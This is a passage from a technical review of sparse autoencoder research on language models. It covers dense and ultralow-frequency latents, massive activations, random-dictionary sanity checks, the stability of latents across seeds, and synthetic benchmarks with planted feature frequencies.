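where e and d are encoder and decoder directions. The score is close to 1 when another latent is nearly opposite in both. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. A latent cannot take negative values, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that varies in both directions, and each may fire up to half the time. A strong axis of Gaussian noise would call for the same arrangement.

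Sun and colleagues report two findings that suggest dense latents are more than directions of high variance. First, one pair consistently reconstructed most of the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, but the other dense latents were only weakly related even to the top five components. Second, the network uses some dense latents. Removing one of these changed the model's uncertainty about the next token far more than removing randomly chosen latents did. A Gaussian surrogate could reproduce such a latent's firing rate but not its effect on the model. However, Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

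The ablation therefore shows that dense latents come from the activations, but not that training produces them. Random layers also stretch some directions more than others, and a randomised transformer might have a dense subspace too. Repeating the ablation on a randomised transformer and on a covariance-matched surrogate would separate these possibilities.

### Massive activations

In many language models, a few tokens have very large values in a few coordinates. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that these massive activations can put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in middle layers along the first principal component (PC1). A TopK SAE limits how many latents fire but not how strongly, so it can build PC1 from several partly aligned latents whose other components cancel out. Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles and found 38 to 106 of them in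 each of ten models.

They do not present histograms, but their counts allow a rough estimate of how often PC1-aligned latents fire. All the SAEs in the table have k = 64:

| Model | Share of tokens with very large activations | PC1-aligned latents active on those tokens | Active on other tokens | Average firing rate (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.4% | 63.1 | 2.9 | 6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.9% | 62.9 | 1.3 | 4% |
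| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.9% | 63.2 | 26.9 | 26% |

In GPT-2, nearly all of the roughly 67 PC1-aligned latents fire together on the large tokens. If most of them rarely fire elsewhere, they should form a narrow peak near 1.4% in the histogram. In Qwen, about 106 such latents account for around 43% of all firings, and at least 19 of them must fire on more than 10% of tokens. Massive activations can therefore produce dense latents, at least in some models.

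Delisle and Tan also ran a one-dimensional version of the dense-subspace ablation, fitting SAEs to activations without PC1 while keeping the text and SAE settings the same. In Qwen, the number of latents that fired on more than about 0.09% of tokens rose from 5,098 to 7,638, out of 14,336. The L0 stayed at 64, but the latents that had been reconstructing PC1 no longer took up places among the top 64, so others could fire more often. In Gemma 2 2B, where PC1 is less dominant, the number rose only from 7,501 to 8,047. These are among the few published measurements of how firing rates respond to a controlled change in the activations.

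The tiles come partly from the network and partly from the SAE. The network's early layers create the massive activations, which attract attention to particular tokens. The SAE divides PC1 among its latents, and does so differently with each random seed.

Massive activations probably do not explain most of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied. Their ablation used the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, where PC1 may matter much less. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1's share of the variance falls from over 90% in earlier layers to 11% in the last. Most of their other analyses used SAEs from *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection for the Gemma 2 models. The training data for these SAEs leave out the special token at the start of each text, which often has the most extreme values. Leaving out the first position cuts PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen the share stays at 99.7%.

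Massive activations also make results from the Gaussian surrogate harder to interpret. In GPT-2, PC1 has about 97% of the variance, so vectors drawn from a surrogate with the same covariance would typically have a component along PC1 about 5.5 times as large as the rest of the vector. Real activations have such a large component on only a small share of tokens. The surrogate could therefore have more dense latents than the real network, so finding dense latents in it would not show that covariance explains the real ones.

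### The dispute over the ultralow-density cluster

Bricken and colleagues regarded the ultralow-density cluster as an artefact of SAE training, both because it lacked interpretable latents and because more of its latents died with longer training, as one would expect if they were already dying. The cluster sometimes overlapped with the ordinary latents in the histogram, especially in wide SAEs with a strong L1 penalty, but the team could still separate the two groups by also plotting each latent's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions.

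The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reached a different view in a replication that Bricken and colleagues published with their paper. Nanda trained an SAE on another one-layer language model and found no dead latents, but more than half of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these rare latents had nearly the same encoder direction, though their decoder directions differed. On one input, 95% of the rare latents fired at once. A second SAE with a different random seed produced the same encoder direction, and Nanda took this as a sign that the direction was "a true thing about the model".

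The two teams may have been studying different groups of latents. Nanda's cut-off of 10⁻⁴ would have counted both the A/16 run's ultralow cluster and its mostly interpretable peak near 10⁻⁵ as ultralow.

Recurrence across seeds is also weaker evidence than it seems. A direction that recurs does not depend on the SAE's random initialization, so it must come from the activations or the training procedure. But it could reflect a simple statistic, such as the average activation vector, which would be the same for every seed. SAEs trained on Neeraj and Sarkar's permuted activations also had highly repeatable latents, even though those data contained no coordination between coordinates.

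The L1 penalty could give an artefact a consistent direction. When a latent that contributes nothing useful to the reconstruction fires on x, the penalty adds λ(w_j · (x − b_d) + b_j) to the loss, where w_j is the latent's encoder direction and b_j its bias. The gradient of this term with respect to w_j is λ(x − b_d), so each training step pushes w_j away from the input that made the latent fire. If those inputs share a component, the penalty pushes the encoder directions of all the useless latents the same way. It does not act on the decoder directions, which can stay scattered, as Nanda found. On this account, each side is partly right, because SAE training creates the cluster and the network's activations determine its direction.

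Nanda's next experiment fits this explanation. When he forced the SAE to be orthogonal to the shared direction, a new ultralow cluster formed around a different direction. If the first direction had caused the cluster, blocking it should have removed the cluster. Dense latents, by contrast, mostly failed to return after Sun and colleagues removed their subspace. However, the rare latents began to fire more often late in Nanda's run. This counts against at least the simplest form of the explanation, because useless latents under steady pressure from the penalty should become rarer.

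Massive activations are an unlikely cause. Like tiles, the rare latents fire together on unusual inputs, but tiles fire on at least 1% of tokens. Delisle and Tan also excluded from their comparisons all latents that fire on fewer than about 0.09% of tokens. SAEs with an L1 penalty, which both early experiments used, did not have the unstable top-ranked latents that tiles cause under TopK.

A decisive control would train SAEs with the same recipe and several seeds on three sets of activations: the originals from the one-layer model, those from a copy of the model with shuffled weights, and the originals with their coordinates permuted. Permutation is better here than a Gaussian surrogate because it preserves the neurons' skewed values. If an ultralow cluster appears in all three, SAE training is enough to create it. If the permuted data also reproduce the shared encoder direction, that direction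 reflects the values of individual neurons and not any feature that combines them. If the cluster appears only with the original activations, Nanda's reading becomes much more plausible.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison, although Bricken and colleagues had already fitted an SAE to a transformer with shuffled weights. Recording the firing rates throughout training would also help, because dying latents should fire less and less often, while latents for a real but rare feature should settle at a stable rate.

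## Random dictionaries and repeated seeds on trained networks

Another kind of control keeps the trained network and its activations but makes part of the SAE random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built three such baselines to test whether good scores show that an SAE has learned meaningful directions. They ran the baselines on real language models and did a separate experiment on synthetic data.

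### Three random baselines

- With a frozen decoder, the directions that latents add to the reconstruction keep their random starting values, while the encoder learns as usual.
- With a frozen encoder, the directions that decide when latents fire stay random. The SAE learns only their thresholds and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, everything learns, but after each training step the procedure pulls back any decoder direction whose cosine similarity with its starting value has fallen below 0.8.

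The frozen encoder is the most relevant of the three for firing rates. A latent's rate depends on its encoder direction and threshold, and an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn both.

The team drew random directions either uniformly or with the same covariance as the real activations. The main results use whichever method worked better for each baseline. For the frozen decoder, matching the covariance worked better, so that baseline contains some information about the network.

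They fitted SAEs to layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text. Each SAE had 32 latents per dimension, or 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. Most of the detailed results are for an L0 of 160, at which every Gemma variant has a mean firing rate of about 0.22%, whether its directions are learned or random.

### How close the baselines come

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with standard deviations over three seeds:

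| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 ± 0.001 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.849 ± 0.025 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 ± 0.001 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.723 ± 0.031 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 ± 0.004 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.797 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 ± 0.004 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.731 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

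Probing picks the latents that best indicate a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, and measures how accurately they predict it, with guessing scoring 0.5. Causal editing swaps latent values between two subjects, such as Paris and Tokyo, to change one fact about one of them without changing others.

No single baseline matches the fully trained SAE on everything. The match reported in the paper's summary combines results from different baselines, with the probing score coming from the frozen decoder and the causal-editing score from the soft-frozen one. The frozen encoder leaves more than half of the variance unexplained, compared with 15% for the trained SAE.

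To measure interpretability, the team had GPT-4o-mini explain 200 latents from each SAE, then tested each explanation on 100 passages, half of which activated the latent. In a single run, trained BatchTopK latents scored 0.90 on average and soft-frozen latents scored 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. So the near-match comes from a baseline that can still learn which inputs activate its latents.

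The team also compared the trained SAEs with five frozen variants in six settings. The trained SAEs' advantage was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Much of the shortfall in probing and editing came from the soft-frozen decoder, which was significantly worse in only two of its 12 comparisons, while the fully frozen variants were significantly worse in 39 of 48. A few of those 39 results were easy to achieve because two of the JumpReLU variants with covariance-based directions explained practically none of the variance. However, with three seeds per SAE, a test can easily miss a real difference.

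Causal editing is also a weak test when the trained SAEs barely beat an edit that does nothing. Such an edit should score about 0.5, because the score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, which leaves almost no room for a baseline to do worse. At layer 12, where the trained SAE scored 0.72, the frozen decoder's gain over 0.5 was only about a quarter as large.

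Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited the standard suite that includes these tests and found its metrics noisier and worse at distinguishing SAEs than researchers had assumed. This supports the claim that a good score doesn't guarantee that an SAE's features were learned. It also means that similar scores are weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

### Dead latents and firing rates

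The baselines' most direct result about firing frequency is the share of dead latents, which the team defined as those that fire on fewer than one token in a million. This share was 0.1% for the trained SAE, 0.5% for the frozen decoder and 1% for the frozen encoder. The frozen encoder's directions are random, so a low dead rate shows that an SAE uses its latents but not that it has learned what they should detect.

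The earlier Gaussian formula may explain why so few latents die. If their spreads vary by about 10%, as in that illustration, practically no latents would fire on fewer than one token in a million at this L0 and width. If the spreads varied by 20%, about 3% of latents would fire that rarely. A dead rate of 1% is therefore unsurprising for random directions.

The paper plots distributions of cosine similarities but not of firing rates. The team plans to release the trained SAEs, so anyone could then produce firing-rate histograms by running them over a few million tokens. The frozen-encoder SAE would be the one to compare with the fully trained SAE. If both had the same spread of firing rates and the same tail of rare latents, those properties would not depend on learned encoder directions.

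A smaller experiment on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, gives tentative evidence. The team searched published SAEs and copies with entirely random weights for latents that fire less than 0.1% of the time, and found them in both. At two of the four layers, some of the trained latents responded to clearer concepts, but at the other two many were ambiguous.

### Why a random direction can have a steady, interpretable rate

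A steady firing rate needs little explanation. Any fixed direction and threshold will give a steady rate on text of the same kind, and so would noise. A latent that fires on 0.22% of tokens fires about 2,200 times in a million tokens, so if the firings are independent, the random error in its measured rate is only about 2% of that rate.

Interpretability depends on how a trained network arranges its activations. The network tends to place related words and contexts near each other, and a random direction treats neighbours alike. More exactly, over many random directions, the correlation between the pre-activations of two activation vectors equals the vectors' cosine similarity. Suppose that a random direction gives one vector a pre-activation in the top 1% of its possible values. The chance that a second vector of the same length is also in its top 1% is then:

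| Cosine similarity of the two vectors | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 54% |

If a latent with a random encoder direction fires on one word, it will often fire on words that the network represents similarly. Its firing rate is roughly the combined frequency of the contexts whose activations lie far along its direction. The team's examples from its soft-frozen and frozen-encoder SAEs include a latent for "terms related to measurements and quantities". With a frozen encoder, any such meaning comes from how the network arranges its activations, because the SAE did not learn the direction.

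### Do SAE directions move during training?

The soft-frozen baseline came from the observation that one JumpReLU SAE had already reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of training, against a final 0.86, while most of its decoder directions remained close to their random starts. The pattern was similar after 10%. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that SAEs may be in a "lazy" regime, in which the encoder learns to choose well among nearly random directions.

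The soft-frozen results are weaker support than they appear. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction that was at right angles to its start. By comparison, the best match for any given direction among 73,728 random ones has a cosine of only about 0.09. The paper calculates that a soft-frozen decoder has a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ of being able to line up exactly with a given feature, but that still allows substantial partial alignment.

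Under a tighter limit, which kept each decoder direction within 18 degrees of its random start (a cosine of at least 0.95), the SAE still explained 0.691 of the variance. A completely frozen decoder with the same kind of random start explained 0.430. Turns of at most 18 degrees thus closed more than 60% of the gap to the fully trained SAE, so directions that look nearly random may contain most of what the decoder needs to learn.

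Comparing SAEs trained from different random seeds is a stronger test, because two dictionaries that stay near their separate starting points should have little in common. If the latents in both decoders kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, two latents turning towards the same target would have a cosine of at most about 0.5 with each other. A match above 0.7, the usual cut-off in seed studies, means at least one of the two turned further than the soft-frozen baseline allows.

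Such matches are common, but they mostly appear later in training. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M from three seeds. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs and unstable if it had none. Among the latents in these two groups, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Fifty million tokens was 5% of the way through training, the same point at which the directions in the JumpReLU SAE had barely moved.

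*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap when the amount of training data varies. BatchTopK SAEs trained on five million tokens from Gemma-2-2B reconstructed activations nearly as well as a reference SAE trained on 500 million, but only 2% of their latents closely matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations accurately before its directions settle. The lazy-training hypothesis may describe this early stage, but it fits poorly with the many latents that later converge from different starts. These studies used different models and SAE designs, so a better test would be to measure how far the directions in the original JumpReLU SAE had moved by the end of its training.

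### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They paired the latents to maximize average similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder both matched the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. On Pythia-160M, 42% of 32,768 latents were shared, compared with 30% of 131,000 on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the Pythia latents appeared in only one SAE.

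Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. They compared only decoder directions and let several latents share one match, which is more lenient. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty and a similar L0 had more stable latents (81%) but explained less of the variance.

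They also ran the random-network control by fitting the same SAEs to a randomly initialised GPT-2. The stable share fell sharply over a wide range of cosine cut-offs, even though the latents could still get high interpretability scores. Recurrence therefore distinguishes a trained network from a random one here, where automated scores may not. However, the scrambled particle data showed that recurrence does not prove learning.

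### Does firing rate predict recurrence?

The evidence is mixed on whether rare latents are the ones that fail to recur in other SAEs. If they were, the left side of a firing-rate histogram could be read as the unreliable part. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent latents in one SAE appeared in all eight others, and the rarest appeared in none. Between these extremes the relation seemed to reverse, and many latents that failed to recur fired more often than latents that all the SAEs shared.

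Gerasimov and colleagues measured mean firing rates of 0.44% for stable latents and 0.18% for unstable ones. The overall mean must be 64/16,384, or 0.39%, so the unstable latents make up about 10% of the dictionary but less than 5% of its firings. The two means differ by a factor of 2.4, or only about 0.4 units on the histogram's logarithmic axis.

Lim and colleagues tested prediction directly, with firing rate as the baseline to beat. For Pythia-70M with k = 64, they tried to tell stable from unstable latents using statistics from a single SAE:

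| Statistic | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Firing rate | 0.610 |
| Mean activation when firing | 0.780 |
| Contribution to reconstruction | 0.802 |
| Neighbour crowding | 0.816 |
| All six statistics in the study | 0.869 |

Neighbour crowding is the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Latents in crowded regions recurred more often, the opposite of what the team had expected. To test whether geometry alone explained this, they randomly rotated the other SAE's dictionary, which preserves its crowding but destroys any correspondence between the two dictionaries. After the rotation, crowding predicted recurrence no better than chance.

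Removing firing rate from the six statistics did not reduce the AUROC. On GPT-2 Small, firing rate alone gave an AUROC of 0.494, no better than guessing. The Pythia result is compatible with a 2.4-fold difference in mean rates. If the logarithms of the rates in both groups were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one power of ten, such a difference would produce an AUROC of about 0.61. The two groups overlap so much that a latent's place in the histogram is little help in predicting whether it will recur. The test excluded latents with fewer than 100 firings in 1.31 million tokens, which make up the far left of the histogram. At k = 64, this removed less than 3% of latents.

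At k = 256, very few latents recurred. Over 69% were dead, and only about 16% of the live ones were stable. Since the firing rates must add up to 256, the average live latent fired on about 10% of tokens. A histogram of firing rates would have immediately shown that this SAE was unusual, so it can help diagnose a badly fitted SAE even if it cannot identify the reliable latents in a good one.

### The same histogram from different latents

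Latents that recur should have similar firing rates in each SAE, because Lim and colleagues found that matched latents fire on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 between their activations. But SAEs can also have similar firing-rate histograms without having the same latents.

Suppose that on 2% of tokens the activations contain a component that is equally likely to point in any direction within a plane. An SAE could represent this component with three latents whose directions are 120 degrees apart. Every point in the plane lies between two of these directions, so two latents fire each time, and each fires on two-thirds of the relevant tokens, or 1.33% of all tokens. Training with another seed might produce the same arrangement rotated by 60 degrees. Each latent's closest match in the other SAE would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would count as shared,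 even though all six latents have a firing rate of 1.33%.

Something similar may happen in real SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different SAEs span nearly the same subspace. They also planted a two-dimensional group of features in synthetic data, and SAEs recovered the plane but learned different directions in it. In GPT-2, however, the subspace has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, so the overlap is less striking than in the synthetic data. They suggest this as one mechanism and do not claim that it explains every unstable latent.

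Two SAEs can have similar firing-rate histograms without sharing subspaces. SAEs with different frozen random encoders would share almost no encoder directions, but both sets of directions would come from the same distribution. If their thresholds and sparsity were also alike, their histograms should be nearly the same, just as two large random samples of people have similar distributions of height. A bin with 1,000 latents in one SAE would typically differ by only a few per cent in the other. Agreement between seeds therefore shows that a histogram is a stable property of the whole procedure, including the text, the network and the SAE's settings. It doesn't show that individual latents are reproducible or that the SAE has learned their directions.

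These seed studies do not compare full firing-rate histograms. Gemma Scope's creators told Paulo and Belrose that they used the same random seed for every SAE, so that public collection would not help with this comparison.

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) separated firing rates from decoder directions in SAEs for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They used one fixed random permutation to reassign every latent's activations to another latent's direction. Each token kept the same number of active latents and the same activation values. The histogram of firing rates was also unchanged, because the permutation only moved rates from one latent to another. In all three models, replacing the network's activations with the shuffled reconstructions changed its next-token loss much more than the original reconstructions did. The pairing of activations with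 directions therefore matters for reconstruction, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that an uninterpretable dictionary could be just as sensitive to shuffling.

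## Synthetic data with planted feature frequencies

Experimenters choose the features in synthetic data and how often each one fires. They can therefore check which features an SAE finds and how common those features are, which they can't do in a language model because its true features are unknown.

### How the generators work

The basic generator builds each sample as

x = Σ b_i c_i d_i

Here d_i is the direction of ground-truth feature i, b_i is 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise, and c_i is a random magnitude. The directions are usually random unit vectors. The probability p_i is the feature's planted firing rate, and the sum of all the p_i is the L0 of the data.

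The synthetic experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* has 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. In its simplest version, each feature has the same probability of being active, p_i = 0.00625, so a sample contains 20 active features on average and usually between 11 and 29.

This generator switches features on independently, whereas real concepts tend to occur together. *SynthSAEBench* adds two kinds of dependence. First, it draws correlated standard normal variables, one for each feature, and switches feature i on when its variable exceeds Φ⁻¹(1 − p_i), which happens with probability p_i. These correlations affect which features fire together but not how often each one fires. Second, it arranges 10,880 of its 16,384 features in 128 trees. A child feature can fire only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" requires "dog", and at most one of a parent's four children can fire at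 a time.

The trees change firing rates. If a parent fires on 20% of samples and the generator switches a child on 5% of the time, the child fires on only 1% of samples, because it can fire only when its parent does. The generator raises the children's probabilities to compensate, but it can't always raise them enough. At most one of four siblings can fire on a given sample, so their rates cannot add up to more than their parent's, and in many families the chosen rates exceed this limit. Across all features, the chosen rates range from 0.4 down to 0.0005, and they add up to about 59 if the generator fits its power law to this range by linear scaling. The benchmark's actual L0 is 34, and by a rough calculation the limit on siblings accounts for the difference. Even with synthetic data, it is safer to count how often a feature fires than to rely on its chosen rate.

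### Constant, log-uniform and Zipfian frequencies

The published experiments use three distributions of p. A constant p gives every feature the same rate, so the histogram of planted rates is a single spike.

Under a log-uniform distribution, the logarithm of p is equally likely to fall anywhere between two limits. With N features, the expected number between p and 10p is

N / log₁₀(p_max / p_min)

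This doesn't depend on p, so the histogram is flat on a logarithmic axis. Under a Zipfian distribution with exponent s, the histogram rises towards the rare end, as it did for tokens, and each tenfold band of frequency holds 10^(1/s) times as many features as the band above it.

Researchers call both of these distributions long-tailed, but they are very different. The table compares them for 3,200 features with rates between 10⁻⁵·⁵ and 10⁻¹·², the range that Korznikov and colleagues used:

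| Planted firing rate | Log-uniform | Power law with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10⁻² | 595 | 1 |
| 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 744 | 9 |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 744 | 91 |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 744 | 911 |
| Below 10⁻⁵ | 372 | 2,188 |

The median feature fires on about one sample in 2,200 under the log-uniform distribution and one in 160,000 under the power law. On average, about 20 features are active under the log-uniform distribution and 0.1 under the power law. An average of 20 active features is therefore impossible with 3,200 features, this frequency range and s = 1. *SynthSAEBench* keeps a reasonable L0 by using a smaller exponent, 0.5, and leaving out rare features.

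None of the experiments below uses feature frequencies drawn from a lognormal distribution, although the lognormal is the hardest alternative to rule out when a histogram looks like a power law.

### Which features SAEs recover

Korznikov and colleagues fitted four kinds of SAE to their data: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct its input from only its first few latents, then from a larger group, and finally from all of them. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, which matched the data exactly. A feature's recovery is the highest cosine similarity between its direction and any of the SAE's decoder directions.

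With constant p, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features and the other three recovered almost none. BatchTopK matched only three of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Yet these three still explained about 67% of the variance. With log-uniform p, all four explained about 71%, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Matryoshka found slightly more features of medium frequency, but missed some of the most common ones.

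Because the distribution is log-uniform, these percentages can be converted into cut-off rates if we assume that each SAE recovers exactly the most common features. The cut-off is a planted rate of about 0.026 for 9%, 0.032 for 7%, and 0.0009 for TopK's 43%. The real boundaries are less sharp, but the estimates suggest why the two experiments came out as they did. The constant rate of 0.00625 is above TopK's cut-off and below those of the other three designs. A single cut-off for each design could therefore explain both results, although the cut-off probably also depends on how common the competing features are.

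The same arithmetic shows how an SAE can miss so many features and still reconstruct well. The rarest 57% of features, which TopK mostly misses, account for only about 1.4% of all firings, so leaving them out barely affects reconstruction. This can't fully explain how the other designs reconstruct well. The most common 7% to 9% of features account for only 50% to 59% of firings, so these SAEs must use some of their remaining latents to approximate features they have not recovered.

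Korznikov and colleagues' data are also unusually crowded, with few dimensions for the features they contain. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) uses a result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If K of N features are active and their directions are known, an ideal method can identify the active ones when the number of dimensions exceeds some multiple of K ln(N/K). For Korznikov and colleagues' data, K ln(N/K) is about 101, and there are 100 dimensions. For *SynthSAEBench* it is about 210, and there are 768. The low recovery may therefore be partly due to crowding as well as rarity. But TopK succeeds with constant p, so at least one SAE design can recover features from data this crowded.

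Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's advantage to its strict limit on the number of active latents in every sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions than a limit on the average. They doubt that this advantage carries over to language models. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs with frozen random parts came close to fully trained ones, as with the other designs. But that comparison does not measure how many true features an SAE recovers, so TopK might still find more of Gemma's features than the other designs.

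### A larger and more structured benchmark

*SynthSAEBench* has five times as many features, and its recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. This mismatch is deliberate, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. SAEs of this size can't give every feature its own latent, so the benchmark averages the latents' F1 scores as detectors of their closest features instead of requiring complete recovery.

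The paper compares five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with 200 million samples for each SAE. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed best but had poor latents. Packing the features into fewer dimensions increased the variance that matching pursuit explained but made its latents worse. The smaller experiment also showed that an SAE can reconstruct well without learning good features.

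Supervised probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the true firings of the 4,096 most common features, did much better, with an average F1 of 0.974. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because several latents can match the same feature, while each probe has its own. But the probe results show that a linear classifier can detect these features from the activations.

Neither number is much evidence about rare features. If we again assume linear scaling, the 4,096th feature has a chosen rate of about 0.4%. The benchmark also reports averages over latents, so we can't tell from it how F1 changes with a feature's frequency.

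One of its ablations varies the firing rates by multiplying every p_i by the same factor, and lowers the SAEs' L0 in proportion. The ranking of the designs stayed broadly the same. This tests whether the results depend on overall sparsity, but not whether they depend on the shape of the distribution, because the whole planted histogram only shifts to the left.

Korznikov and colleagues had worried that their own data lacked correlations, so they also ran their four designs on this benchmark. Recovery here is the average, over true features, of the highest cosine similarity with a learned direction:

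| Design | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK is again clearly ahead, so its advantage does not require independent features. All four designs recovered more with k = 100 than with k = 20, although the data have an L0 of only 34.

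Matryoshka comes last here but had the best latents in the benchmark's own tests, so the ranking of SAE designs on synthetic data depends on the set-up. The two teams probably used different widths. With 4,096 latents, even perfect recovery of 4,096 features would give an average cosine similarity of only about 0.36 over all 16,384 features, because the nearest latent to an unmatched feature typically has a similarity of about 0.15. TopK's average of 0.825 is far higher, so either these SAEs were much wider than the benchmark recommends or the average covers fewer features.

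### Longer tails are not always harder

To find out how the shape of the tail affects recovery, an experimenter has to change the exponent. *Beyond SAEs* does this with four exponents and four numbers of features, all in 768 dimensions and with a target of 60 active features. The score is the average cosine similarity between true and learned directions after one-to-one matching. For TopK SAEs the results were:

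| Zipf exponent | 3,072 features | 6,144 features | 9,216 features | 12,288 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant p) | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

With 3,072 or 6,144 features, a longer tail makes recovery worse. With 9,216 or 12,288, TopK does worst when all features are equally common. Its score of 0.18 for 12,288 features is barely above the 0.15 or so that random directions would give.

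A long tail may help because the SAE can make progress by learning the most common features first. With 12,288 equally common features, none stands out, whereas with an exponent of 1, the 1,000 most common features account for roughly 70% of all firings. This explanation fits SAEs with an L1 penalty less well. At every size, they recovered much less with an exponent of 1 than with constant p. For 3,072 features, recovery was 0.33 with an exponent of 1, compared with 0.98 with constant p.

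At the highest exponent, the formula for p gives the six most common features probabilities of 1 or more, which the generator caps at 1. These six features are then active on every sample, and the average number of active features drops from 60 to about 50. Some of the difference between the first and last rows may come from this change rather than from the tail.

These results limit what one can conclude from TopK's 99.9% in the smaller experiment. TopK recovered 32 equally common features per dimension in that experiment but fails with 16 in this one. The two experiments differ in the number of active features and perhaps in the amount of training, and it is unclear which difference matters.

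Features can be recovered even when their frequencies have a long tail. The paper's method, ConSDL, drops the encoder and searches for the best latent values separately for each sample. It recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings. So for frequencies in this range, the data contains enough information to recover the features, and the failures come from how SAEs learn.

O'Neill and colleagues narrow down where the difficulty arises. They compared equal frequencies with a Zipfian distribution (s = 1) in three tasks, and measured how well the estimates correlated with the truth:

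- When the training data included the true feature values, so that an encoder only had to learn to predict them, the best scores rose from about 0.6 with equal frequencies to 0.8 with Zipfian ones.
- When the methods knew the true directions but not the values, the scores rose from about 0.75 to 0.85.
- When the methods had to learn both, as an SAE does, the scores fell from between 0.7 and 0.8 to between 0.5 and 0.6.

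This suggests that unequal frequencies mainly make the directions harder to find. But the generator also makes rare features weaker. If frequency and magnitude are both inversely proportional to rank, the tenth feature is active a tenth as often as the first and is a tenth as large, so it contributes only a thousandth as much variance. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a feature's rarity from the effect of its small magnitude.

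### Control SAEs with a known quality

Researchers can also use synthetic data to check tests of SAE quality. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on *SynthSAEBench* and added four whose quality was known in advance. One was an oracle whose latents have the directions of the 4,096 most common features and fire exactly when those features do. The other three were damaged copies of a trained SAE, two with random weights and one with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. In one of the random copies, Chanin adjusted the threshold to match the trained SAE's L0.

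Some standard measures did badly. One deletes the latents most associated with an unwanted cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and scores how much less the classifier relies on that cue. It ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Probing with 16 latents barely distinguished the trained SAEs. Almost every one had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features within its coverage, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

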